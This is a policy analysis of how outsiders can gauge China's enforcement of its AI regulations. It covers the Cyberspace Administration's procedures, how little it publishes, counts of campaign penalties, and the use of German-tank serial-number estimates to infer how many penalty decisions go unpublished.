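# How outsiders can tell whether China enforces its AI safety rules

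## China's AI rules and why their enforcement is hard to see

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, each for one technology or use, and has no single AI law. The first rule, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022, making China one of the first countries to place binding duties on AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote most of the rules and leads their enforcement. Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety pledges, and Beijing and Washington have recently begun a dialogue on AI. If Beijing says that its AI companies obey a safety rule, how could anyone outside China check?

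Outsiders can learn only so much from the regulator's published decisions. Officials settle much of their business with companies in meetings and through orders that China's penalty law does not oblige them to publish, and they have wide discretion over which formal penalties to make public. Researchers therefore work indirectly, by counting the published penalties, estimating how many more exist, studying registration lists, interviewing company staff and testing the products themselves. How much these methods can reveal depends on what the rules require, who enforces them and at what stage information is lost.

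### What the rules cover

Six binding instruments matter most. The dates and duties in the table come from two legal guides, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. "Filing" (beian) means registration with the CAC.

| Instrument | In force since | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Services that select or rank content for users | Filing and a security assessment for services that can sway public opinion; a way for users to switch personalisation off |
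| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Tools that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes | Checks on users' real identity; marks on synthetic content |
| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China | Lawful training data; prevention of unlawful output; filing before launch for services that can sway public opinion |
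| Labelling rules (measures and a mandatory standard) | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content and the platforms that spread it | Visible labels and hidden markers in the file's metadata; checks by platforms |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | 1 January 2026 | AI in general | No detailed duties for companies; the state is to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight |
| Measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Companion chatbots and similar services | Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI; intervention when users become dependent; no virtual partners for minors |

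Almost all of this concerns content and public order. The generative AI measures forbid output that endangers national security or the socialist system, along with terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The deep synthesis provisions forbid fake news and the removal of labels. The algorithm provisions target fake accounts, manipulated search rankings and designs that lead users into addiction. Services must file and undergo a security assessment if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", in DLA Piper's translation. A model's skill at designing a pathogen or breaking into a network does not trigger these requirements. A chatbot that explained how to build a weapon would presumably breach the ban on content that endangers national security, so the content rules do cover some dangerous capabilities, but only when a user gets an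 answer.

Loss of human control also comes up in measures on the ethical review of AI technology, which the industry ministry and ten other departments issued in spring 2026. (Latham & Watkins date them to 20 March, DLA Piper to 3 April.) Organisations whose AI work carries ethical risks must set up an ethics committee, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may also need a review by outside experts. Legal 500 traces the measures in part to worry about humans losing control over safety-critical applications. This concern is narrower than the common one in the AI safety literature, that a general-purpose model could escape its developers' supervision.

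The Chinese documents that deal most directly with control of AI are not legally binding. A national standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. In April 2026 it consulted on draft guidelines that list the weakening of human control among five main risks of AI. Its July 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, recommend giving an agent as few access rights as possible and requiring confirmation for high-risk operations. Regulators often consult recommended standards when judging whether a company has met its legal duties, according to Legal 500, so a prudent company may treat such documents as compulsory, but outsiders cannot assume that it does.

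The generative AI measures also exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so they would not cover a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own staff. A December 2025 draft of the human-like AI measures likewise left out companies' internal use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

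The voluntary pledges are more relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, touch on the safety of these models, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. Agreements between governments could also cover dangerous capabilities, but they bind states, and each state has to make its own companies comply. A foreign partner would therefore be relying on China's domestic enforcement, which is hard to see from outside.

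### Who enforces, and by what steps

The CAC heads a hierarchy of local offices that reaches down to the counties. It answers to the Communist Party and not to the State Council, China's cabinet, as Jamie Horsley, who studies Chinese administrative law, pointed out in a 2022 analysis for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She also found that the central office usually leaves penalties and preliminary talks with companies to its local counterparts. Its $1.2 billion fine on the ride-hailing company Didi was an exception.

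Predicting which local office will take a case can be hard. Under the CAC's enforcement procedures, in force since June 2023, an office has jurisdiction where the violation occurred. WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023) lists the places this covers: the company's registered address, its main place of business, the place where it filed its service, and the locations of the server, the users and their devices. A popular chatbot has users everywhere, so under this wording many offices could open a case against it, and the first to do so keeps the case. Outsiders have no single docket where they could look up the company.

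Other agencies work alongside the CAC, so one faulty product can concern four agencies, including the CAC. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues fraud and crimes involving deepfakes. Since November 2018 it has also had its own powers to inspect internet companies, under rules that appear in DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications and imposes penalties through provincial communications administrations. The State Administration for Market Regulation deals with misleading claims about AI products and unfair competition.

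A formal case at the CAC starts with an inspection, a complaint, an assignment from a higher office or a referral from another agency. Before opening a case, officials may make inquiries, inspect and run tests, as long as they do not restrict the company's property or personal rights. Once a case opens, at least two officers collect evidence and draft a proposed penalty. Officials tell the company the proposed penalty, and the company may respond. It can also ask for a hearing if it faces a large fine or an order to stop operating. WilmerHale notes that officials may also hold a "regulatory conversation" with the company before they decide. The decision is due within 90 days, with 60 more for complex cases and longer still for the most complex.

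Companies meet the sanctions in roughly this order of severity:

1. A regulatory summons (yuetan), a meeting at which officials tell the company to correct its conduct. The CAC set out rules for summoning internet news services as early as 2015, in a text that China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services (2015)* (2015) describes.
2. An order to correct, usually with a deadline.
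3. A warning or a circulated notice of criticism.
4. A fine or the confiscation of illegal gains.
5. Removal from app stores, suspension of the service, or loss of a licence.

Local documents show that officials normally start with the mildest measures, though they can skip steps and, in particular, have an app removed from app stores early. Under the Beijing Public Security Bureau's (北京市公安局) penalty scale for the Cybersecurity Law, which predates the 2026 amendments, a company that neglected its basic network security duties first received a warning and an order to correct the problem. It was fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refused or if harm resulted. The cyberspace office in Yinchuan (银川市互联网信息办公室), a city in north-western China, has a list of powers that sets out a similar sequence for internet news services that carry banned content. The office first issues a warning and a deadline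 to correct the problem. In serious cases or after a refusal, it suspends news updates and imposes a fine of 20,000 to 30,000 yuan.

### Why regulators publish so little

The publication requirement in China's national statute on penalties, whose text appears in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021), doesn't cover most of this activity. Article 48 requires agencies to publish penalty decisions that have "certain social influence", but the types of penalty listed in Article 9 include neither the summons nor the order to correct. A company that fixes its chatbot after a meeting with officials has not been penalized in the legal sense, so Article 48 doesn't require anyone to disclose the case. Under Article 33, officials must not punish a company that commits a minor violation, corrects it promptly and causes no harm, and they may also spare a first offender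 who did slight harm. Favoring correction over punishment in such cases is a defensible policy, but it makes enforcement much harder to measure by counting penalties.

Whether agencies must publish the remaining penalties depends on what "certain social influence" means. In *论行政处罚决定有限公开规则* ("On the rule of limited disclosure of penalty decisions"), Wang Ruixue (王瑞雪, 2023) traced the phrase to the 2019 regulations on open government information. The first draft of the revised law had no such qualifier for publishing penalty decisions, and legislators added it late in the process. They chose it over more familiar legal tests, such as the public interest or the seriousness of the violation, which left agencies with a new and undefined test.

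Wang complains that agencies publish too much. Her evidence comes mostly from fields where the government compiles companies' penalties into public credit records. The clearest example is the State Administration for Market Regulation, whose 2021 rule on publicising penalties (*市场监督管理行政处罚信息公示规定*) requires local offices to post every decision from the ordinary procedure on a national website, normally within 20 working days, unless the only penalty was a warning. The posts come down after three years, or after three months for small fines and notices of criticism, so a late count misses some. Wang found that Shanghai's police ran a database of penalties that anyone could search by name. One county health bureau even published a table of cases in which it had decided not to impose a penalty.

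So the statute alone cannot explain why the CAC publishes so little. Article 48 lets one agency post nearly everything and another very little, and the industry ministry has a third reading. Its *关于《工业和信息化行政处罚程序规定（征求意见稿）》的说明*, a note explaining its draft penalty procedures, treats the law as providing for publication of "major" penalties. Horsley offers a better explanation for the CAC. She argued that, as a Party body, it does not appear to be an "administrative organ" in the technical sense, and so may not be subject to the parts of the penalty law that it chooses not to adopt. Its 2022 draft procedures copied many of the law's protections for companies, including the 90-day deadline and the wider right to a hearing, but left out the duty to publish decisions of social influence. When she wrote, the CAC had not published the full decision in any of its cases, including Didi's. Her reading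 concerns a draft and the practice of 2022, but it explains why outsiders should not apply the market regulator's disclosure rate, the share of official actions made public, to the CAC.

Secrecy rules further limit what becomes public. Article 50 requires officials to protect state secrets and trade secrets they learn of in a case, and an AI company's training data or model design could easily qualify as a trade secret. Records of formal penalties should exist even when they are not public, because Article 47 requires agencies to document each case from its opening to the execution of the decision and to archive the result. Agencies may keep no comparable file for a summons.

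### From published cases to what companies do

A rule, its enforcement and compliance with it are easy to confuse. Comparisons of national AI policies usually measure the rule. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the policies of China, six other countries and the European Union from official texts, and states that its scores do not estimate success in enforcement. Enforcement intensity is how likely a violation is to be found and punished, and how heavy the punishment is. Compliance is whether a company does what the rule requires, for whatever reason. It may fear a fine, be unable to launch without filing, or already do what the rule asks. Compliance can be high with almost no enforcement, and violations can be widespread even when a regulator punishes often.

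The best-known argument that Chinese enforcement is lax comes from Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It argues that the rules look restrictive on paper but the government applies them leniently, because it makes AI policy while also investing in the industry, supplying it and buying from it, and so has little wish to hold it back. This is plausible, but it predicts regulators' behaviour from their incentives instead of measuring what they do, and it predates the labelling rules. Legal 500 sees a shift towards active supervision since then, citing a nationwide CAC campaign in April 2026 against unfiled services, missing labels and other violations, and a public complaints platform that opened in June. The campaign shows that regulators are making an effort, but not what share of violators they caught.

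Zhang's examples also show that hidden enforcement can be strict. In February 2023, according to press reports she cites, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms. Later that year, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. A researcher who relied on published penalty decisions would have found no trace of the instruction to Tencent and Ant.

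A simple identity keeps the possibilities apart:

**published cases = violations × chance of detection × chance of a formal penalty × chance of publication**

Each chance is conditional on the step before it. Write *V* for the number of violations in a period, *D* for those that regulators discover, *F* for those that end in a formal penalty and *P* for the penalties that become public. Then *P* = *V* × (*D*/*V*) × (*F*/*D*) × (*P*/*F*), and the middle terms cancel. The identity holds by arithmetic and assumes nothing about China. Its use is to show how little *P* reveals alone. Here are three invented regulators, each with ten published cases a year:

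| Regulator | Violations | Detection | Formal penalty | Publication | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive and secretive | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Vigilant, few violations | 50 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Vigilant, mostly informal | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 100% | 10 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The first regulator catches one violation in ten. The third catches half but deals with nearly all of those by summons, so its published record is badly misleading even though it is complete.

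Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If published cases double in the year of a campaign, regulators may have looked harder, fined companies that they would earlier have only summoned, or publicised a larger share of their fines as a warning to others. Companies may also have broken the rule more often. These factors affect one another. If detection rises from 10% to 50% and frightened companies cut their violations from 1,000 to 100, regulators discover 50 violations instead of 100. If they still punish the same share of the violations they discover and publish the same share of those punishments, published cases fall by half in a year when enforcement became much stricter.

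The identity counts cases but ignores the size of the penalty, which is half of what enforcement intensity means. It also omits summonses that officials choose to publicise and apps that vanish from a store without a published decision, so researchers have to record these events separately. Working out the compliance rate from the number of violations also requires knowing how many services the rule covers. Fifty violations among a hundred chatbots would suggest much lower compliance than fifty among five thousand.

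To estimate any one of the four factors, an outsider needs evidence on the others that does not come from the case count. Testing a sample of products can give an estimate of violations that is independent of the regulator. Company staff may know how often discovered faults lead to meetings and how often to fines, and gaps in the numbering of published decisions offer some evidence of how likely a decision is to be published. Detection is the hardest to estimate, because not even the regulator has a list of the violations it missed.

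## Counting the penalties that regulators publish

The simplest of these methods is to count the penalties that regulators announce. A researcher collects notices from the CAC and its local offices, the police and the market regulator, and records each case's date, place, company, the rule it broke and the sanction. The researcher then uses the number of cases per quarter or year as a proxy for how strict enforcement is, and takes a doubling to mean that enforcement has become stricter. The method costs little, needs no access to officials or companies, and can be repeated by anyone with the same documents.

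Coding the notices takes judgement. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action over missing AI labels against three products of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: the video editor CapCut, the character-chat app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. A researcher could count this as one notice, three products or perhaps a dozen measures. The CAC attributed the measures to local cyberspace authorities without saying which ones, so the researcher must leave the location blank or guess.

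Penalties are also hard to date, because a notice often gives only the day of publication. In one batch of cases the CAC published in September 2026, one company had left a weak password in place since 2020 and another had been collecting too much user data since 2022. A count by publication date measures when the CAC chose to publish, which may be long after the violation and some time after the penalty.

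### The record up to November 2026

The broadest official figures are the CAC's totals for 2025, reported by the regulatory news service MLex in *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, so a researcher who counted only fines would miss most of the regulator's contacts with companies. The totals cover all online enforcement, including data security and personal information, and the CAC gave no separate figure for AI.

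Cases against individual AI companies are few, and most do not name the company. In December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing, a municipality in south-western China, penalised an AI platform in its Rongchang district. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) does not name the platform, but reports that the operator had not set up the required security and moderation systems and that its chat function had produced prohibited material. Officials formally warned the people responsible and set a deadline for correcting the problems.

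The first large penalty counts of 2026 came from the labelling rules. On 12 February the CAC announced penalties against accounts that had posted AI-generated content without labels, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). The ByteDance action followed on 28 April. On 30 April the CAC began a campaign, a burst of enforcement on one theme for a fixed period, against what it called irregularities in AI applications. The first phase of the campaign, part of the CAC's Qinglang ("clean and bright") series, dealt with unfiled models, weak moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels. The second dealt with uses of AI: false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and fake accounts for hire.

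The first results, on 6 July, named five well-known companies: Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The CAC was praising them. The law firm Merits & Tree summarised the notice in its *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly") for July 2026, where the five appear as examples of companies that take their responsibilities seriously:

- Huawei had added a check of filing and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba had improved its matching of digital fingerprints and its keyword blocking.
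- Zhipu had built a moderation model that handles several kinds of media.
- MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI.
- DeepSeek had built anomaly detection into its collection and preparation of data.

Neither this summary nor the one in MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) mentions a violation by any of the five or an order against them. But the headline of Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026), goes on to list the five as companies involved in the investigation. A researcher who coded from that headline would count five of China's leading AI companies as offenders, and might count MiniMax twice because the headline calls it Xiyu, from its Chinese name.

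The second-phase results, which the CAC published on 2 September, do not include those of the first phase. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, lists the two sets of totals separately, and the second has far fewer products than the first. The table shows both sets beside the other mass totals. The CAC gives most of these figures as "more than" a round number.

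| Announcement | Items removed | Accounts acted on | Sites, apps and other AI products acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse campaign, first phase (June 2025) | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content (February 2026) | 543,000 | 13,421 | none reported |
| AI applications campaign, first phase (July 2026) | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| AI applications campaign, second phase (September 2026) | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |
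| Impersonation of public figures (November 2026) | 47,000 | 3,961 | none reported |

The first row comes from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The last row comes from 新华网's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), the state news agency's reprint of a CAC notice of 6 November. The notice lists accounts that used AI to impersonate celebrities on WeChat, Douyin and other platforms, with most of each account name masked. The CAC also said it had dealt with platforms where the problem was serious, but did not name them or state the penalties.

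Translation can make penalties look harsher than they are. MLex reported that the July campaign shut down 26,000 accounts, but the verb in the Chinese text, *chuzhi* (处置), means only that officials or platforms dealt with them. That could include a temporary ban or a limit on posting.

On 15 September the CAC also published ten typical cases, which are examples a regulator selects to instruct others. Most concerned data leaks, hacked websites and personal information. The two on AI appear in full in 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that generated text and images without visible labels or hidden markers and had skipped its security assessment. Officials ordered it offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. Officials warned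 the company and ordered it to make corrections. Neither AI case ended in a fine, though six of the other eight cases did.

### Equal counts from unequal enforcement

Even with a complete and perfectly coded record, the number of published cases could stay steady while enforcement changed greatly, if the chance of detection and the chance of publication moved in opposite directions. In this invented example, companies commit 1,000 violations in each of two years.

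| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Formally penalised | 100 (50% of those) | 25 (50% of those) |
| Published | 10 (10% of those) | 10 (40% of those) |

The number of published penalties can stay flat while enforcement weakens. For example, the chance that a company ignoring the rules is discovered might fall from one in five in the first year to one in twenty in the second. If the number of violations stays the same and the regulator publishes four times as large a share of its penalties in the second year, the published count will not change, and the regulator will have concealed the decline, perhaps without meaning to. Likewise, a regulator that quadruples its detection rate but publishes a quarter as large a share of its penalties will appear to have changed nothing.

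Totals like the CAC's for 2025 help because they include penalties whose decisions were never published. In the example, the totals would fall from 100 to 25. But they can't show whether penalties fell because regulators detected a smaller share of violations or because companies committed fewer. If regulators penalize half the violations they find, 25 penalties could come from 1,000 violations of which they found 5%, or from 250 of which they found 20%. In the second case, companies would have improved while enforcement stayed the same. The 2025 totals also cover the whole internet, so they don't show how many penalties involved AI.

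Small counts also fluctuate by chance. If cases came independently at a steady average of 10 a year, the yearly count would fall between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years. A rise from 10 to 15 would therefore be weak evidence that enforcement had changed. Real cases come in batches, which makes the swings larger.

### Which cases become public

Typical cases are the most detailed part of the record but the least representative. The CAC said it published examples from its summer campaign for *jingshi jiaoyu* (警示教育), or education by warning, according to the notice reproduced in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Officials with that aim pick clear violations of rules they want others to notice. The ten cases of September 2026 come from nine provinces and municipalities, and nearly every one illustrates a different fault. A random sample of a year's penalties would probably repeat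 the same faults more often.

The CAC also chooses how many cases to include in each batch. It had published ten a year earlier as well, on 16 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). A count of typical cases each September would therefore show no change between the two years, even if enforcement had changed. The share of AI cases in a batch is a little more informative because it reflects the regulator's priorities, but it isn't evidence of the risk of getting caught.

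Small local companies seem to take up more of the list than their share of the market. The Chongqing platform, the Sichuan mini-program and the Jiangsu websites are little known, while the major developers mostly appear in official notices as good examples. Large companies may comply better, since they have legal departments and more to lose. Regulators may also treat them differently. According to the September campaign notice, Zhejiang's office gave major platforms individual compliance consultations, and Guangdong's held working meetings with the main platforms and pressed several apps one by one to correct their faults. None of these steps produces a case that a researcher could count. The ByteDance action is an important exception, because it shows that the CAC will publicly name one of the country's largest technology companies, although the published measures were limited to warnings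 and penalties on staff.

When the CAC withholds a company's name and writes only "a certain technology company in Sichuan", outsiders cannot tell whether the company has offended before, how large it is, or whether a provincial office has already published the case. A dataset may therefore count the same violation twice or record a repeat offender as two different companies.

A researcher who watches only the CAC will also miss enforcement by other agencies. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the police published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. Most ended in administrative penalties on individuals. In one case a man falsely claimed that a car company's genuine video was made with AI, so a search for "AI" would count a case in which nobody used the technology.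 Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of the companion app Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic output. That is probably the heaviest sanction anyone in China's AI industry has faced over a chatbot's output, and it would not appear among the CAC's warnings and fines.

Some enforcement actions become public only because someone asks about them. In spring 2026 reporters from Nandu, a news group in Guangzhou, tested several companion apps and found sexual content and a mode for minors that users could skip with one tap. Their follow-up, *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), reports that the cyberspace office of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, told them on 28 May that it had required EchoMe, one of the apps, to leave the app stores until it fixed its faults. Removal can hurt a small company more than a fine. EchoMe was still missing from the stores when the article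 appeared on 21 July.

### Large totals without a denominator

The mass totals avoid some of these problems, since the CAC presumably adds up everything its offices report. But the number of removals doesn't show how well the rules are enforced without the number of violations for comparison. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian 2026), an analysis for the Oxford China Policy Lab, compares the 960,000 items that the 2025 campaign cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos that Chinese users upload every day. At that rate, users upload nearly 8 billion videos in two months, or about 8,000 for each item removed.

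This comparison shows the scale but doesn't give a detection rate, because most of those videos broke no rule and the 960,000 items were not all videos. The number of AI-generated audio and video clips is a closer denominator. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts it at more than 2 billion for 2025. That is about 330 million clips in two months, or about 340 for each item removed. This total still includes properly labeled clips and many that nobody posted. Calculating a detection rate would require the number of unlawful items, which no source gives.

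Without knowing how many violations occur, we can't tell from penalty counts whether enforcement is becoming stricter or weaker. Between the first phases of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, which lasted about equally long, the number of items removed rose about sixfold, accounts penalised sevenfold and products penalised fourfold. But Xinhua also reports that the output of AI clips grew 14-fold in 2025. If unlawful items had grown at the same rate, a sixfold rise in removals would mean that the authorities were catching less than half the share they had caught before. Nobody knows whether unlawful items did grow that fast. Better labelling by AI tools should have slowed their growth, and the complaints platform that the CAC opened in June 2026 may have helped officials find more of them.

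The totals also depend on who removes content and who reports the removals. Platforms take down most content themselves, under their own rules as well as the state's. Qian reports that Rednote, the social network known in China as Xiaohongshu, dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026, about thirty times the number in the first phase of the national campaign that followed. Either the official totals omit much of the platforms' own work, or platforms and regulators count different things.

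Removal counts by province also depend in large part on where companies have their headquarters. On 12 June 2025 Shanghai's office reported more than 820,000 removals, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Eleven days later MLex gave the national total as 960,000. If both offices counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of removals. Rednote and the video site Bilibili, both based in Shanghai, were among the platforms the office had ordered to act. A researcher who mistook removals by province for a measure of strictness would conclude that most of China barely enforces the rules.

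Removal counts mainly measure how much work regulators and platforms did. A platform that blocks unlawful videos before anyone can post them has fewer to delete, so its totals fall as its compliance improves. Officials who have to show results have a reason to prefer higher totals.

### Whether campaigns last

Both AI campaigns began in late April and ran through the summer, so published penalties peak between June and September. A researcher who compared one summer with the following winter would mistake this seasonal drop for a collapse in enforcement. Comparing the same phase of successive campaigns avoids this mistake, as long as the themes match. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns can be compared this way because both began with AI products and labelling, then turned to rumours and impersonation.

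It is harder to tell whether companies keep to the rules after the officials move on. Researchers have studied this question in other areas of Chinese regulation for two decades. In *Implementation of Chinese Environmental Law* (2006), the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found that campaigns against pollution and illegal land use could overcome local resistance and quickly raise the number of penalties, but that the gains were hard to sustain once the pressure eased. In *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* (2012), Sarah Biddulph, Sean Cooney and Ying Zhu took a more favourable view of campaigns to recover migrant workers' unpaid wages. They argued that campaigns can also shape lasting law, because officials learn from them which rules are missing.

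Campaigns seem to be one way the CAC prepares companies for a new rule, which fits the argument of Biddulph and her colleagues. The 2025 campaign pressed platforms on labelling in the months before the labelling rules took effect. The 2026 campaign was under way when the measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July, and its second phase targeted companion apps with vulgar characters.

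Evidence on lasting compliance is thin and mixed. After the action of February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk still found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, more than a month into the national campaign, Qian found plenty there and on WeChat's video channels. One of the companion apps that the Nandu reporters had tested added identity checks after the new measures took effect, but it kept offering sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. These are spot checks by a few people, with no count of the videos or chats they looked at. They show that violations persisted despite the campaigns, but not whether there were fewer than before.

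Other companies made changes that will probably outlast any campaign. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the features that let users create and chat with AI characters in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the largest chatbots. The Doubao and Qwen features closed on 15 July itself. 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in a state science newspaper, links the closures to the new measures, although Doubao's notice cited a product adjustment. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) told Nandu that the platforms could not check every character their users had made, so they closed the feature to be safe. Millions of users lost a service, but a count of penalties would not include this. The timing makes it hard to tell how much of the effect was due to the campaign and how much to the new measures.

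Qian concludes that regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to keep it within limits. If Qian is right, peaks in enforcement are how the system normally works, and the periods between them matter just as much. A proper test would measure the share of unlabelled content before, during and after a campaign, which cannot be calculated from published penalties.

### What counts can still establish

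Published cases are weak evidence of how often regulators enforce a rule, but good evidence that they have enforced it. The ByteDance action showed that the CAC would apply the labelling rules to a major company within eight months of their taking effect. The Jiangsu case showed that a company can be liable even if it only passes questions on to other companies' models. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese data law, advises such intermediaries to assess their own duties instead of relying on the model's developer. It also identifies one of the ten September cases, on facial recognition in a property company's offices, as the first it had seen under Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The first published case under a rule is more informative than an increase from ten cases to fifteen.

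Published cases also show the range of known sanctions, which for AI services runs from a summons to an order to go offline. Fines are mentioned only in general terms. According to the September campaign notice, officials used warnings, fines, removals and closures against AI products whose operators refused to correct faults, but the notice does not match any penalty to a product. Heavier fines may exist, but a company relying on the published cases would expect to lose access to its users before it lost much money.

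The published AI cases concern labels, missing assessments, pornography, rumours, impersonation and harm to minors. None concerns a model that helped someone build a weapon or break into a network, or one that acted outside its developer's control. The closest example is the CAC's praise for MiniMax, which shows that officials know about AI-written viruses and consider blocking them part of a company's duties.

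The absence of such cases has several possible explanations. Companies may not have broken any rule of this kind, or regulators may not have looked for violations. Officials may have settled a case in a meeting, or kept it secret because it touched on national security. The binding rules also barely cover dangerous capabilities, so regulators have little to enforce. Published penalties cannot show which of these explanations are correct, but no public case supports the claim that China already punishes companies for dangerous AI capabilities.

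## Estimating what regulators leave unpublished

Outsiders could learn much more from published penalties if they knew what share of all penalties regulators publish. Scholars of China have found two ways to estimate this share without the regulator's help. One uses the serial numbers that Chinese agencies put on their documents. The other compares the official record with a list of cases from a separate source, such as the lawsuits that listed companies must report to investors. Both methods come from research on court and policy documents, which Chinese authorities publish in much larger numbers than AI penalties.

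### The serial-number estimate

Suppose an office numbers its penalty decisions consecutively from 1 each year, and outsiders can find four of them, numbered 3, 8, 14 and 21. The office must have issued at least 21 decisions that year. It probably issued a few more, since the last decision of the year is unlikely to be among the four that became public.

The gaps in the numbering give an estimate of how many decisions the office issued after number 21. The four public decisions are numbered 3, 8, 14 and 21, so 17 lower numbers are missing: two before 3, four between 3 and 8, five between 8 and 14, and six between 14 and 21. The average gap is 4.25. If the gap above 21 is about average, the office issued about 25 decisions in all, and about 16% of them are public.

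In general, let *k* be the number of public documents and *m* the highest number on any of them. Then *m* − *k* documents below *m* are missing, and they fall into *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. Adding one such gap to the highest number gives the estimate:

**estimated total = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1**

Statisticians call this the German tank problem. From 1943 the economic warfare staff of the US embassy in London studied serial numbers on captured German equipment to work out how much Germany was producing. According to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026), conventional intelligence put tank production in June 1940 at 1,000, the estimate from serial numbers was 169, and German records examined after the war showed 122. The serial-number estimate was 39% too high, while the intelligence estimate was about eight times the recorded figure. *Lessons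 from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the formula and shows that it gives the best estimate when the numbers run consecutively from 1.

Four documents allow only a rough estimate. If the office had issued 43 decisions, four chosen at random would all be numbered 21 or lower less than 5% of the time. Any total from 21 to 42 is therefore reasonably compatible with the evidence, which puts the disclosure rate between 10% and 19%. The percentage error shrinks quickly as more documents become public, even if the disclosure rate stays the same. The estimate typically misses by about five documents, or a fifth of the total, when 4 of 25 are public, and by about six, or 2%, when 40 of 250 are.

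### When the numbers mislead

The formula works only if the numbers run in an unbroken sequence from 1 and the public ones are spread across that sequence as a random draw would be.

The Allies already had trouble with gaps in serial numbers when they estimated German tank production. According to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023), gearboxes were numbered without breaks, but each tank model had its own blocks of chassis numbers, with gaps between the blocks. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) describes blocks of one hundred numbers that manufacturers only partly used, so analysts had to estimate each block separately.

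Chinese penalty numbers can mislead in a similar way. In March 2025 the Chaoyangmen Subdistrict Office (2025), a neighbourhood authority in Beijing, fined someone 500 yuan for piling up materials outside a building. The decision is number 100007 of that year. Applying the formula to this single number gives an estimate of about 200,000 decisions by the office in 2025, which is absurd. The leading digits are probably a code, and the fine was probably the seventh in its series.

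If the starting number is unknown, the researcher can add the average gap between the observed numbers to both ends of their range, a method Clark and colleagues cover in the second half of their paper. For the numbers 3, 8, 14 and 21, this raises the estimate from 25 to 29. If an agency assigns numbers when it opens cases, the total will include cases that officials later dropped.

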